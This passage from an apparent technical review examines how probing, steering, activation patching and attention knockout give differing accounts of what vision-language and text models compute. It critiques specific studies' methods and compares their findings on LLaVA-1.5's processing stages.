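The data may explain much of the ranking. For entities, each pair of images showed the same photograph before and after the object was edited out, so the two differed mostly in the object. For abstract concepts, the pairs were stock photographs of opposites, such as peace and war. Photographs of doves and battlefields differ in much besides peace, and the vector will include all of those differences. The judge was also told to accept words "highly related" to the target, which is probably an easier standard to meet for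 a broad emotion than for a particular object. It was also told to accept texts that had expressed the concept before steering, as long as they still did afterward.

Success also depends on the intervention's strength, $\alpha$. In a test of several values, success rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.1 to 1. At $\alpha = 5$, it was high in the intermediate layers but fell sharply in the last ones, where the vector overwhelmed the other information the model needed to produce coherent text.

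Deng and colleagues also subtracted vectors for entities. The model then mentioned the object much less often, especially when they intervened in deeper layers. This supports the view that the model needs something along that direction to name the object. But a second measure, which they call the logit boost, rose to between a million and a hundred million for the same object's word:

$$\text{boost} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{steered}}}}{e^{z_{\text{base}}}}$$

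where $z$ is the word's score before softmax. They explain this as compensation: cross-attention layers keep supplying visual evidence of the object, and the model pays more and more attention to it.

This explanation has two problems. The Qwen and LLaVA models in the study have no separate cross-attention layers for images, so the extra evidence would have to come through ordinary attention to the image tokens. More importantly, the boost is calculated without the scores of other words. If subtracting the vector raised all scores by 16, each word would have a boost of about 8.9 million and no probability would change. The boost can therefore rise while the model mentions the object less, even if no compensation occurs. Comparing the object's score with those of competing words would show whether there is anything to explain. Deng and colleagues say that their account of compensation needs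 evidence from other methods.

### States that the model never produces itself

A steering vector can change an answer by activating something that plays no part in the model's ordinary processing. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. A network has to tell class A from class B using states of four numbers. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for B. One unit in the next layer computes

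$$u = \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

This unit is zero for all four natural states, and two other units identify class A. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5), for which $u = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 + 0.5 = 0.5$. The network now outputs "A" only because of a unit that no natural input activates, while the two units that normally identify A are still at zero.

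This vector is a difference of means applied at a strength of 1, as in Deng and colleagues' experiments. It also works on the other B state, but there it activates one of the normal units. The answer is "A" in both cases, so a success rate cannot distinguish the normal mechanism from the abnormal one.

Deng and colleagues do offer a check. They divide the effect of the vector on the concept's score by the effect of real images of the concept, and find ratios between 0.78 and 0.98. A ratio near 1 means that the two effects are equally large, but they could still arise in different ways. At the last layer the ratio would be almost exactly 1 by construction, since the vector is the average difference between the states from which the model computes its scores. (Normalisation could change it slightly.)

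Patching a single direction can also make the network appear to use that direction when it doesn't, as Makelov and colleagues showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In a version of the paper's example, a network has three hidden units. The first equals the input but has no connection to the output. The second affects the output with a weight of 2 but is zero for every input. The third equals the input and affects the output with a weight of 1, so the network uses only this unit to compute its output. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 1 into an input of 0, along the direction that gives the first two units equal weight. The patch adds 0.5 to each of them, and the second unit raises the output by 1. Patching the third unit would raise the output by the same amount, so the researcher could mistake the patched direction for the one the network uses.

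Completely replacing the first two units exposes the problem, because the second unit stays at zero and the output doesn't change. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison and cites a case from Makelov and colleagues' experiments on a language model, in which patching one misleading direction in a feed-forward module lowered the preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole module raised it by 8%. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov's group that such effects can still be meaningful. Salazar and colleagues avoided this particular problem by always replacing whole hidden states.

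In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tried to measure how often interventions succeed in this way in four text-only language models. They first planted hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every test prompt, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them. Checking whether the edited state looked normal didn't help identify these cases. In a pronoun task, the edited states were closer to natural states when the success relied on a planted pathway than when it was genuine.

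A better check was to force later neurons back into the ranges they have in ordinary runs with the same answer, and see whether the answer remained. In unmodified models, this check flagged none of the successful whole-state patches and at most 0.2% of the successful mean-difference edits. These low rates are reassuring for the two methods that matter most here. But the check can miss a pathway that combines neurons in an unusual way while each stays within its normal range. Liu and Chen planted some of these pathways too, and the check caught at most 2.6% of the successes that depended on them. It also covered only the last token, and nobody has yet shown that the low rates found in unmodified models hold in multimodal models.

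Even a patch between two real pictures creates a somewhat unnatural state, because question tokens carrying information about a square don't normally occur with an image of a circle. Noise takes the model further from ordinary conditions. A changed answer could therefore result from the unnatural state rather than from the information that was altered. In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza recommend varying the strength of an intervention and repeating it on a control task where it should not help. They raised all low values in the final hidden state to a set minimum. Multimodal models detected and counted objects better with a moderate minimum and worse with a higher one, but did not show the same improvement on a control task about left and right. A steering experiment could take both precautions and also test a random vector of the same length as the steering vector.

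### What interventions cost

Yu and Lee recommend probing partly because it needs no "custom tracing infrastructure". Interventions also have a reputation for being slow. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that activation patching requires another full run of the model for every layer and position.

An experiment like that of Salazar and colleagues still requires a modest number of runs. Patching 200 pairs of images in three groups of tokens at each of 32 layers takes 200 × 3 × 32 = 19,200 runs, plus 400 to store the original states. A patch at layer 20 leaves the first 19 layers unchanged, so software can skip them. Skipping unchanged layers saves about half the work overall. Training a probe on 100 classes takes more runs, 100,000 with 1,000 images per class or 30,000 with 300. Salazar and colleagues estimate that all their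 experiments on three families of models took a few days on a single graphics processor.

How much work each method takes depends on the question. Researchers can reuse the states stored for one probe to train probes for any other label the images have. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so patching each one separately would multiply the number of runs by several hundred. Steering takes a lot of computation when the model has to write a description each time. Testing 5,000 images at each of 32 layers would require 160,000 descriptions, and a judge would have to read them all.

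Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It estimates the effect of a patch from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each state:

$$\mathrm{AP}(\ell) \approx \left(a_\ell^{\text{clean}} - a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal{M}$$

Here $a_\ell$ is the state at layer $\ell$ in each run and $\mathcal{M}$ is the measure of the model's output. Two forward runs and one backward run per pair cover every layer and position. However, the formula assumes that the output changes in proportion to the change in the state. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with real patching in two models that control robots, and the two methods agreed closely in one model but not in the other. They used attribution patching to choose promising layers and then ran real patching on those layers.

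Probing requires less code than patching, and this saving is more certain than any saving in computation. With a last-token probe, the researcher only reads one state per layer. With patching, she has to find where the image and the question begin and end, which each model family marks differently, and match positions between the two runs. In a model such as Qwen2-VL, where the number of image tokens depends on the picture's resolution, the two pictures also need compatible sizes. Liu and colleagues had to write separate adapters for four model families before they could apply the same patching procedure to all of them.

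## Does a model use the information that a probe can read?

Researchers have found two kinds of mismatch between what a probe can read from a hidden state and what affects the model's output. In some cases, a probe can read a fact from the state, but removing that fact doesn't change the output. In others, changing the state changes the output even though a probe can recover little from that state.

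### Information that a text model did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained text models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these models only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the resulting sentence vectors still distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, where chance is 50%. For models trained on the same number of ordinary sentences, the probe's accuracy was 80% to 83%.

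Much of this information came from an earlier stage of training, because the models started from word vectors that already reflected grammar. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense in one model fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above chance. Similarly, a breed probe on LLaVA-1.5 may succeed because CLIP's training separated the breeds, whether or not LLaVA's own training rewarded the distinction.

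This design establishes that a model had no need of the information, but the model might have used it anyway. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly in BERT, a text model that predicts words from their context. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's hidden states and measured whether its predictions got worse. To do this, they first train a linear probe for the property. If the probe reads a single direction $w$ of length one, they replace each state $h$ with

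$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

which leaves that probe nothing to read. They then train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
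|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 31.8% | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 86.1% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes read phrase boundaries quite well, but removing that information did not harm BERT's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. The last row is less informative because the procedure removed up to 738 of the state's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful.

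In this experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, so the task was close to copying. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9% and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than the random controls did. They also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. So BERT may still use the boundaries elsewhere in the network, even though they were nearly useless at the one place tested.

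The same paper assumes that a model cannot use information if a probe predicts it no better than chance. This holds at best for components that read the state linearly, as the probe does.

### A network that counts shapes

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, applied probing and patching to the same tokens of one small image classifier, a vision transformer with 12 layers. Like CLIP, the classifier turns the patches of a picture into tokens that can all use information from one another. It also adds a summary token, called CLS, that starts out the same for every picture, and it computes its answer from that token's final state.

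They trained the network to count one to ten black shapes, either squares filling one patch or rectangles filling three. They made 100 pictures for each count and kept a quarter for testing. The network counted the shapes correctly in every test picture.

In their basic pair of pictures, one shows a square and a rectangle, and the other shows only the same square. In six experiments, they copied the states of some tokens from the run on one picture into the run on the other, one layer at a time.

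| States copied | From | Into | Change in the count | Layers where this worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rectangle | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Early |
| The empty patches in the rectangle's place | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Early |
| The square | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| The square | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Two shapes | One shape | 1 to 2 | Final |
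| CLS | One shape | Two shapes | 2 to 1 | Final |

Copying the square's token changes the count, which is surprising because both pictures contain the same square in the same place. By the middle layers, the token must therefore contain information about the rest of the picture.

Huang and Chang then trained linear probes to read the count from a single token, using a random object token, a random background token and the CLS token from each picture. In the middle layers, the probes did poorly on object tokens, although copying such a token changed the answer. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on object tokens, although copying one no longer had any effect. Accuracy on CLS rose above 90% in the middle layers, before copying CLS had any effect.

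The mismatch in the middle layers may arise partly because the two methods were tested on different tasks. In the basic pair, the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2 or back, whereas the probe had to distinguish counts from one to ten. A probe that separated one shape from two but confused seven with eight would score badly, even though it read the information that the patch transferred.

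The results for pairs with more shapes fit this explanation. When one picture had one shape and the other had three, copying the rectangle's states raised the count from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3. When the pictures had one and four shapes, copying the states of the rectangle and a square raised the count to 3 at most. The object tokens seem to hold a rough indication that there are more shapes, but not the exact total, and the probe and patching results agree on this. A probe trained only to tell one shape from two would be a fairer comparison.

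The result for the final layers follows partly from the model's design, because only the CLS state affects the answer after the last layer. The object tokens lost their influence slightly earlier, which is more informative.

The CLS result also does not prove that the network ignores the count stored in CLS at the middle layers. When Huang and Chang replaced the CLS state, the object tokens still carried the original picture's count, and later layers could write it into CLS again. They similarly suggest that attention keeps transferring information from the object tokens to CLS until the final layers, but they call this explanation preliminary. They found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of pictures, all tested on one network and with one kind of synthetic image.

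### Image classes in LLaVA-Next

Image tokens in a multimodal model can apparently also become readable by a probe but unused by the model. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to classify images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes using the average of LLaVA-Next's image tokens. Throughout the language model, the probes did about as well as classifiers built on specialised image models.

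To test whether a model uses class information, researchers steered all the image tokens along the average difference between two classes. When they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. Steering worked best in the early layers. Setting all image tokens to zero in early layers ruined the descriptions, but doing so after layer 12 hardly affected their coherence, even though a probe could still read the class there.

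Coherence is a poor measure of whether the model still uses the image. The human raters who checked the scores had to choose the more grammatical text, so a fluent description of the wrong object could still be rated as coherent. The declining effect of steering is better evidence that image tokens matter less in later layers. But the layer at which they stop mattering probably depends on the model and the task, since Salazar and colleagues found that patching image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B still affected recognition in deep layers.

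The steering vectors also differed from the probe's weights. Suppose that a hidden state has two numbers, $(1+n,\ n)$ for beagles and $(-1+n,\ n)$ for huskies, where $n$ is random noise. The average difference between the breeds is $(2, 0)$, so steering changes only the first number. The best probe has the weights $(1, -1)$, because subtracting the second number cancels the noise. The probe therefore uses the second number even though it doesn't depend on the breed, while a model could use only the first. Successful steering along the average difference shows that the model responds to a direction that separates the classes, but the probe may be reading a different direction.

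### The features behind a probe's direction

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed a probe's direction in a text model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed the model to answer factual questions incorrectly and used the general truth direction $t_G$ of Bürger and colleagues, which separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing it at layer 20 flipped 18.1% of the model's "True" or "False" answers, so the model does use something along that direction.

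They then used a sparse autoencoder to find which parts of the direction were responsible. This is a network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, which in this study had 16,384 features. Removing the 16 features closest to the probe's direction flipped only 6% to 7% of answers, while removing 16 random features flipped about 1%. Removing 16 features that ranked high both for closeness to the probe and for the sensitivity of the model's answer to them flipped the most answers, 12.1%.

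The paper's title somewhat overstates this result. Closeness to the probe doesn't measure how active a feature is, and a rarely active feature contributes little to either the probe or the answer. Tiwari and colleagues also picked the 16 features that contributed most to the probe's actual score. Removing those features flipped 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction. The probe did help find features that the model uses, but its weights alone were not enough to identify them.

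The third set shows the opposite gap. Removing it flipped about twice as many answers as removing the closest features, but shifted the probe's score by only 5%, compared with 16% for the closest features. The study covers mainly one model at one layer. Almost all the flips were from "True" to "False" (86 of 90 in one sample), so the model did not become more truthful.

### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

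When a probe recovers the correct answer from a model that gives the wrong one, this does not by itself show that the model knows the answer but does not use it. Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, come close to this conclusion about models that read documents. They asked three multimodal models yes-or-no questions about colours and shapes, the spelling of a word, the parts of a page, and charts. For every model and task, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the model's answers.

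The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, with probes on the last token. The final two columns show the model's answers after fine-tuning (further training on labelled examples) on the same task.

| Task | Probe, original model | Answers, original model | Answers, all layers fine-tuned | Answers, last 20 layers fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 92.8% | 68.0% | 92.3% | 68.6% |
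| Spelling | 79.8% | 54.4% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| Parts of a page | 92.9% | 66.5% | 83.4% | 67.7% |
| Charts | 70.5% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 63.3% |

One rival explanation is that the probe was trained on labelled examples, 100,000 of them for most tasks, whereas the original model received only the question. Even a linear probe learns from labels which direction to read and where to draw the boundary between yes and no, although the worry that a probe has itself "learned the task", as *Pareto Probing* (2020) puts it, is usually about complex probes.

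A probe can be much more accurate than the model just because it puts the boundary between "yes" and "no" in a different place. Suppose the model scores "yes" 3 points above "no" when "yes" is correct, and 1 point above when "no" is correct. It then always answers "yes" and gets half of a balanced test right. A probe that reads the same difference and has learned a boundary of 2 gets everything right. The model's scores already separate the two kinds of question, and its errors come from a bias towards "yes". Researchers could test for this by choosing the best boundary for the model's own scores on the training examples and measuring accuracy again.

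The fine-tuning results suggest that labels explain much of the gap. With labelled examples, the model's answers about colours and shapes became almost as accurate as the probe on the original model, but its answers about spelling remained much less accurate than the probe. Kawasaki and colleagues stress that fine-tuning all layers never closed the gap, because the probes on the fine-tuned model improved as well. Still, these results don't show whether the model learned to use an answer it already had or learned to work out the answer.

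Fine-tuning the last 20 layers is a better test. Kawasaki and colleagues chose these layers because they begin just after the second sharp rise in the probe's accuracy. If the answer was already available by then and the later layers merely failed to pass it on, training those layers should have helped. But the model's answers hardly changed on any task, even though the training also adjusted the output matrix. Fine-tuning the middle layers, by contrast, raised accuracy on colours and shapes to 93.2%. Unless the last layers needed a higher learning rate or more training, this is evidence against the view that the model has already computed the answer but fails to use it.

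The other rival is that the probe combines signals that the model never combines. Suppose that a hidden state has $k$ independent cues to the answer, each with normally distributed noise. For each cue, the averages for "yes" and "no" are $d$ standard deviations apart. The best linear probe then has an accuracy of

$$A = \Phi\left(\frac{d\sqrt{k}}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With $d = 1$, one cue gives 69% and nine cues together give 93%. A model that relied on one of the nine would fall 24 points short of the probe, about the gap in the first row of the table. No component of that model would represent the combined answer before the probe added up the cues. Whether the model "knows" the answer then depends on whether scattered evidence counts as knowledge, and many readers would probably say that it doesn't.

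The data for the spelling task could also favour the probe. The wrong spellings were a smaller model's misreadings, such as "Spencerlan" for "Spencerian". Many of them are probably not words, so a probe could learn to detect odd spellings in the question without using the picture. Running the same probe without the picture would show how much this helps.

Kawasaki and colleagues also kept only examples that this smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, got wrong, which removed 78% of the data. If the small model had answered the same yes-or-no questions, a probe could score higher by recognising which answer a Qwen model tends to give and predicting the opposite. The larger Qwen model would do worse on these examples insofar as it shares the small model's mistakes.

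If a probe needed only a few dozen labels, or learned from questions about colours and then worked on questions about page layout, the probe's success would be harder to attribute to its training. Researchers would still have to remove the probe's direction from the model's activations in the runs that gave wrong answers to find out whether the information influenced those answers.

### Blue bananas

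Some errors arise when a picture contradicts what the model has learned. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten multimodal models pictures of objects in altered colours, such as a blue banana, and asked for the colour. Depending on the model, the visible colour outscored the usual one in 58% to 96% of 493 pictures. Linear probes at a tenth of the model's depth had an AUROC above 0.86 in every model. Their confidence differed by less than 0.03 between pictures the model went on to answer correctly and those it got wrong. The paper concludes that the models detect the visible colour but prior knowledge overrides it.

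Comparing right and wrong answers gives stronger evidence than an overall gap, but it is not entirely clear what the probes detect. The paper describes the probes' label as the visual attribute, yet its limitations section recommends probes trained on specific attribute labels as a more targeted test. If the existing probes only distinguished altered pictures from normal ones, equal probe confidence would not show that "blue" was equally readable for right and wrong answers.

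Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then patched nine of the models with states from a picture with the usual colour. They patched at the layer where the visible colour first reliably outscored the usual one, which they found with the logit lens rather than a trained probe. Replacing the states of all tokens changed the answer from the visible colour to the usual one in 60% to 84% of 100 pictures, while replacing only the last token's state did so in 0% to 1%.

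The first of these results is not evidence that the chosen layer is special, because it would occur at any layer. Once every position holds its state from the yellow banana's run, the remaining layers can only repeat that run, so the model must begin its answer in the same way. Replacing only the image tokens' states, however, had at least 70% of the full effect, and in most models nearly all of it, while replacing only the text tokens' states had almost none. At this depth, then, the models were still taking the colour from the image tokens. The last token's state already favoured the visible colour, but replacing it made almost no difference, much as with CLS midway through the counting network.

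These patches turned correct answers into wrong ones, so they do not show what happens when the model fails. To test that, researchers would have to patch the image tokens in runs where the model called a blue banana yellow, and measure the score of "blue". If the score fell, the model had used the visible colour but given more weight to something else, as in the paper's account of prior knowledge overriding vision. An unchanged score would mean that the model had not used the colour, which is the only case that "knows but does not use" describes.

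The paper's steering experiment gives some support to that account. The researchers steered all tokens of three models along the average difference between altered and normal pictures. Accuracy on 293 new pictures rose by 1.4 to 3.4 points at the best of five layers.

Steering corrected between 15% and 33% of the wrong answers and made a few correct answers wrong. It used an average over many objects and colours, which could hardly have supplied "blue" for one particular banana. In the corrected cases, the colour probably came from the model's own states, and steering gave it more weight.

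Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied the opposite error. Given a picture of a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, five models named the usual colour in only 18% to 56% of cases. To find the attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention module) responsible for these correct answers, the researchers patched one head at a time at the last token and selected those that shifted the answer most. Removing this small group switched 68% to 96% of the answers from the usual colour to the visible one. When the question asked for the visible colour, removing them changed at most 7.5% of answers.

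These interventions worked at the last token, where Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found almost no effect. Depth probably explains much of the difference, because the decisive layers began 52% to 76% of the way through the network. Lietzow's group also swapped states between two questions about the same picture, rather than between two pictures.

Lietzow and colleagues decoded the selected heads' outputs through the model's vocabulary. A few late heads had the visible colour among their top 20 words in over 80% of examples. Most of the others almost never produced either colour, although patching them affected the answer. A trained probe might still recover the colour from these heads. Or the heads may instead carry information about whether to follow the picture or memory. A colour probe would then fail, but a probe for the source of the answer would succeed. In the Qwen and LLaVA models,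 the selected heads gave the image 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention when the question concerned the visible colour, which fits this second possibility.

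## Do probes and interventions give the same account of the same model?

LLaVA-1.5-7B is the best model for comparing probes with interventions, because researchers have applied probing, attention knockout and activation patching to it. Yu and Lee used probes to divide it into stages, and Salazar and colleagues used patching to find which tokens its answers depend on. Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed knockout evidence, tracing how information moves from the picture to the answer.

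### What attention knockout found

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from GQA, a large set of questions about real photographs. They chose six question types that the models usually answered correctly, averaging about 920 questions each.

| Question type | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an attribute | What was used to make the door, wood or metal? | 1,000 |
| Choose a category | Which piece of furniture is striated, bed or door? | 1,000 |
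| Choose a relation | Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed? | 964 |
| Compare two objects | What is common to the bike and the dog? | 570 |
| Check a logical statement | Are there either women or men that are running? | 991 |
| Find an object's position | In which part of the image is the dog? | 1,000 |

They tested LLaVA-1.5 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of LLaVA-Next, using only questions that the model in question answered correctly. For each question they recorded the probability $p_1$ of the answer word. They then blocked one connection in a window of nine adjacent layers, recorded the new probability $p_2$ of the same word, and calculated the relative change:

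$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100$$

A fall from 0.9 to 0.63 is a change of -30%, although the answer is still the model's first choice. The measure therefore detects damage that does not affect accuracy.

The detailed results are for the 13B model, which has 40 layers. Blocking the question's tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability by an average of about 60% in layers 0 to 4. It caused a separate fall around layer 10, which averaged about 21% for four of the question types and was smaller for comparisons and logical statements. Blocking the last token from attending to the question mattered mainly in the middle layers, where it lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30% for questions about attributes. Blocking the last token from attending to the image made almost no difference, except for a slight fall on questions about position.

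Zhang and colleagues divided the image tokens into those that overlapped the objects named in the question and all the others. Blocking the other tokens accounted for most of the first fall, and blocking the object tokens accounted for most of the second. They conclude that the question's tokens receive information about the whole scene first and about the relevant objects later. Background tokens usually outnumber object tokens, which could explain why blocking the background had the larger effect early on, but not why blocking the objects had the larger effect later. The result also held when they left out the few image tokens with unusually large vectors (3.3 of 576 on average), which may store information about the whole picture.

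These layer numbers are approximate. A nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8, so a fall recorded at layer 4 could come from a transfer several layers later. Zhang and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 15 layers on one question type and found both falls in the same order at every width, though the falls gradually merged as the windows grew. The order of the falls is therefore better established than the exact layers where they occur.

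In the 7B model that Yu and Lee probed, the order was the same, but the first drop was "rather smaller" and the question tokens received less information from the rest of the image.

### Three accounts side by side

The table compares the accounts by depth and token. The knockout column gives the order found in both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, and the patching columns use the results of Salazar and colleagues for the 7B model.

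| Depth | Probes on the last token | Knockout | Patching, spatial tasks | Patching, recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Layers 1–4: the breed is slightly readable and wording matters little | The question's tokens take in the whole image | The answer depends on the image tokens | The answer depends on the image tokens |
| Early to middle | Layers 5–11: wording affects the breed probe | The question's tokens take in the relevant objects | The influence moves to the question's tokens | The answer depends on the image tokens |
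| Middle | Layers 12–15: "semantic reasoning" | The last token reads from the question's tokens | The influence moves to the last token | The answer depends on the image tokens |
| Late | Layers 16–32: answer formatting | Blocking attention has little effect | The answer depends on the last token | The influence moves to the last token |

The accounts agree most closely about the end of the process. Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token and found that the answer first appeared in lower case, its probability rising from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. The capitalised form, which the model outputs, replaced it later. Yu and Lee also place the content of the answer before its form. However, the logit lens only reads the hidden state, as a probe does, so this agreement is between two ways of reading the model, and no intervention has confirmed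 it.

On recognition, Zhang and colleagues' knockouts point to the text-mediated pathway, while patching points to the direct one. But none of the six GQA question types is a plain request to name an object. Three of them also include two answer options, and in Qwen3-VL-4B listing the options was enough to shift recognition towards the text-mediated pathway. Both findings may therefore be correct for the questions each study used.

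That cannot be the whole explanation, because Salazar and colleagues' own knockouts on LLaVA-1.5-7B also point to the text-mediated pathway. Besides the large loss from keeping image information out of the question tokens, blocking the last token from attending to the question lowered performance by 16.5 percentage points on recognising shapes and 47.2 points on locating them. The same block did not lower Qwen3-VL-4B's performance on either task. LLaVA-1.5 seems to depend on the question tokens more than Qwen3-VL does, even where patching suggests that LLaVA-1.5 gets information directly from the image.

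### Visual information at the last token in layers 1 to 4

The accounts are hardest to reconcile in the early layers. Yu and Lee say that layers 1 to 4 write visual information into the last token, and they call this stage visual grounding. Zhang and colleagues found that the last token receives the information that matters for the answer much later, around the middle of the network. (Their abstract says "higher layers" and their results section says "middle layers", but neither means the first four.)

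A knockout in nine layers could miss an early transfer, because the last token can still attend to the image in the other layers. Salazar and colleagues avoided this problem by blocking the last token from attending to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy on seven sets of photographs changed by between -4.7 and +4.4 points, so accuracy on those questions depended little on what the last token took directly from the image in any layer.

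There is also evidence that knockout can detect an early direct transfer where one exists. Zhang and colleagues gave detailed captions instead of pictures to Vicuna-13B, the language model from which LLaVA-1.5-13B was built. Information flowed from the captions to the last token in the lower layers, whereas they saw almost no such flow with images.

Patching also indicates that the reading that decides the answer comes after layer 4 on either pathway, even for recognition, where the last token appears to read the image directly. If replacing the image tokens at layer 10 changes the answer, then what the last token took from the original image tokens in layers 1 to 9 was not enough to determine it.

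Yu and Lee's probes may still have correctly detected some visual information. The last token contains some information about the picture from layer 1 onwards, whether or not anything later uses it. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the summary token also held the count well before replacing that token had any effect. If the visual information in Yu and Lee's "visual grounding" layers is present but unused, that name is misleading, because it suggests that the answer depends on what those layers do.

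The early signal may also be too weak to support any claim, because Yu and Lee do not compare their "subtle" early rise with results from random labels or an untrained language model.

Zhang and colleagues' first fall occurs in the early layers, so the image does inform other tokens there, and one could defend the name on that basis. But Yu and Lee did not probe those tokens, which belong to the question, and the fall was smaller in the model they studied than in the 13B version.

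I lean towards traces that are present but unnecessary, but the tasks differ too much to settle the question. Zhang and colleagues left out simple yes-or-no questions such as "Is the apple red?" because they were too easy, and Yu and Lee's anchor prompt is a question of this kind. Knockout also measured effects on the answer, while the probes predicted the breed, which did not affect the answer.

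### Finding layers first and intervening afterwards

Two studies from 2026 used both probes and interventions on the same models and tasks. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B for the coordinates of a box around a named object. They first trained linear classifiers at each layer to predict where in the picture each image token came from. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the position was hard to predict at the start of the language model and easiest to predict around layer 12. In InternVL, it was easiest to predict around layer 7.

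They then blocked all tokens after the image from attending to the object's tokens, four layers at a time. In LLaVA-1.5, this hurt localization most in roughly the layers where position was easy to read, which supports the probe results. In InternVL, it hurt most in the middle and later layers, well after the probe's peak at layer 7, so the best layer for a probe was a poor guide to where the information mattered. The model may work out positions early and use them later.

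Next, Schaumlöffel and colleagues narrowed the search to individual attention heads. They ran the model on pictures with the object digitally removed, and patched in one head's output from a run on the original picture. Like Salazar and colleagues' restoration score, their measure is the share of the gap between the two runs that a patch closes. It uses perplexity, which falls as the correct answer becomes more likely, instead of the answer's probability. Only a few heads had large effects. In LLaVA-1.5 these heads clustered in layers 11 to 16, both for localization and for a yes-or-no question about whether the object was present. In InternVL they were in layers 16 to 22.

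The yes-or-no result may be the closest thing to an intervention test of Yu and Lee's "semantic reasoning" stage, which covers layers 12 to 15 of the same model and rests on a similar question. It supports the claim that something important happens at that depth. But Schaumlöffel and colleagues patched each head at every prompt token, so the heads might be carrying the object's identity into the question's tokens rather than determining the answer at the last token.

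The study also concludes that models identify an object before they locate it, partly because removing the heads most important for classification badly damaged localization. This evidence is weaker than it seems because, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 20 of the 50 most important heads for classification were also among the 50 most important for localization, so removing one set removes much of the other. A fairer test would remove only the heads that matter for classification but not for localization.

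The position probe could read the place of each image token, but a further intervention suggests that LLaVA-1.5 relies on which region an object covers and not on how the tokens inside it are arranged. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues shuffled the tokens inside an object, LLaVA-1.5-7B's localization score stayed at 35.3%, whereas shuffling all the image tokens reduced it to 1.9%. They extend this conclusion to InternVL, where it fits much less well, since shuffling within the object lowered the score from 72.6% to 37.7%.

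*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta et al., 2026) studied a more abstract task. A model sees two sample pictures labeled with an invented name, such as "XXX", and has to decide which of two new pictures is also an XXX. One new picture repeats the samples' pattern, such as small-large-small, with different objects. The other reuses the samples' objects but breaks the pattern.

At each layer, the hidden states at the last token of each of the four pictures were compared. A layer got a high relational score if the samples were most similar to the picture with the same pattern, and a high object score if they were most similar to the picture with the same objects. In Qwen3.5-4B, the object score was higher in the early layers, and the relational score overtook it at a relative depth of about 0.45. This happened at about 0.30 in the 9B version and never happened in the 0.8B version.

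The crossing looks more dramatic than it should. Each score is a correlation between the six similarities among the pictures and an ideal pattern of ones and zeros. The two ideal patterns have a correlation of -0.5 with each other, so when a layer's score for one rises, its score for the other tends to fall.

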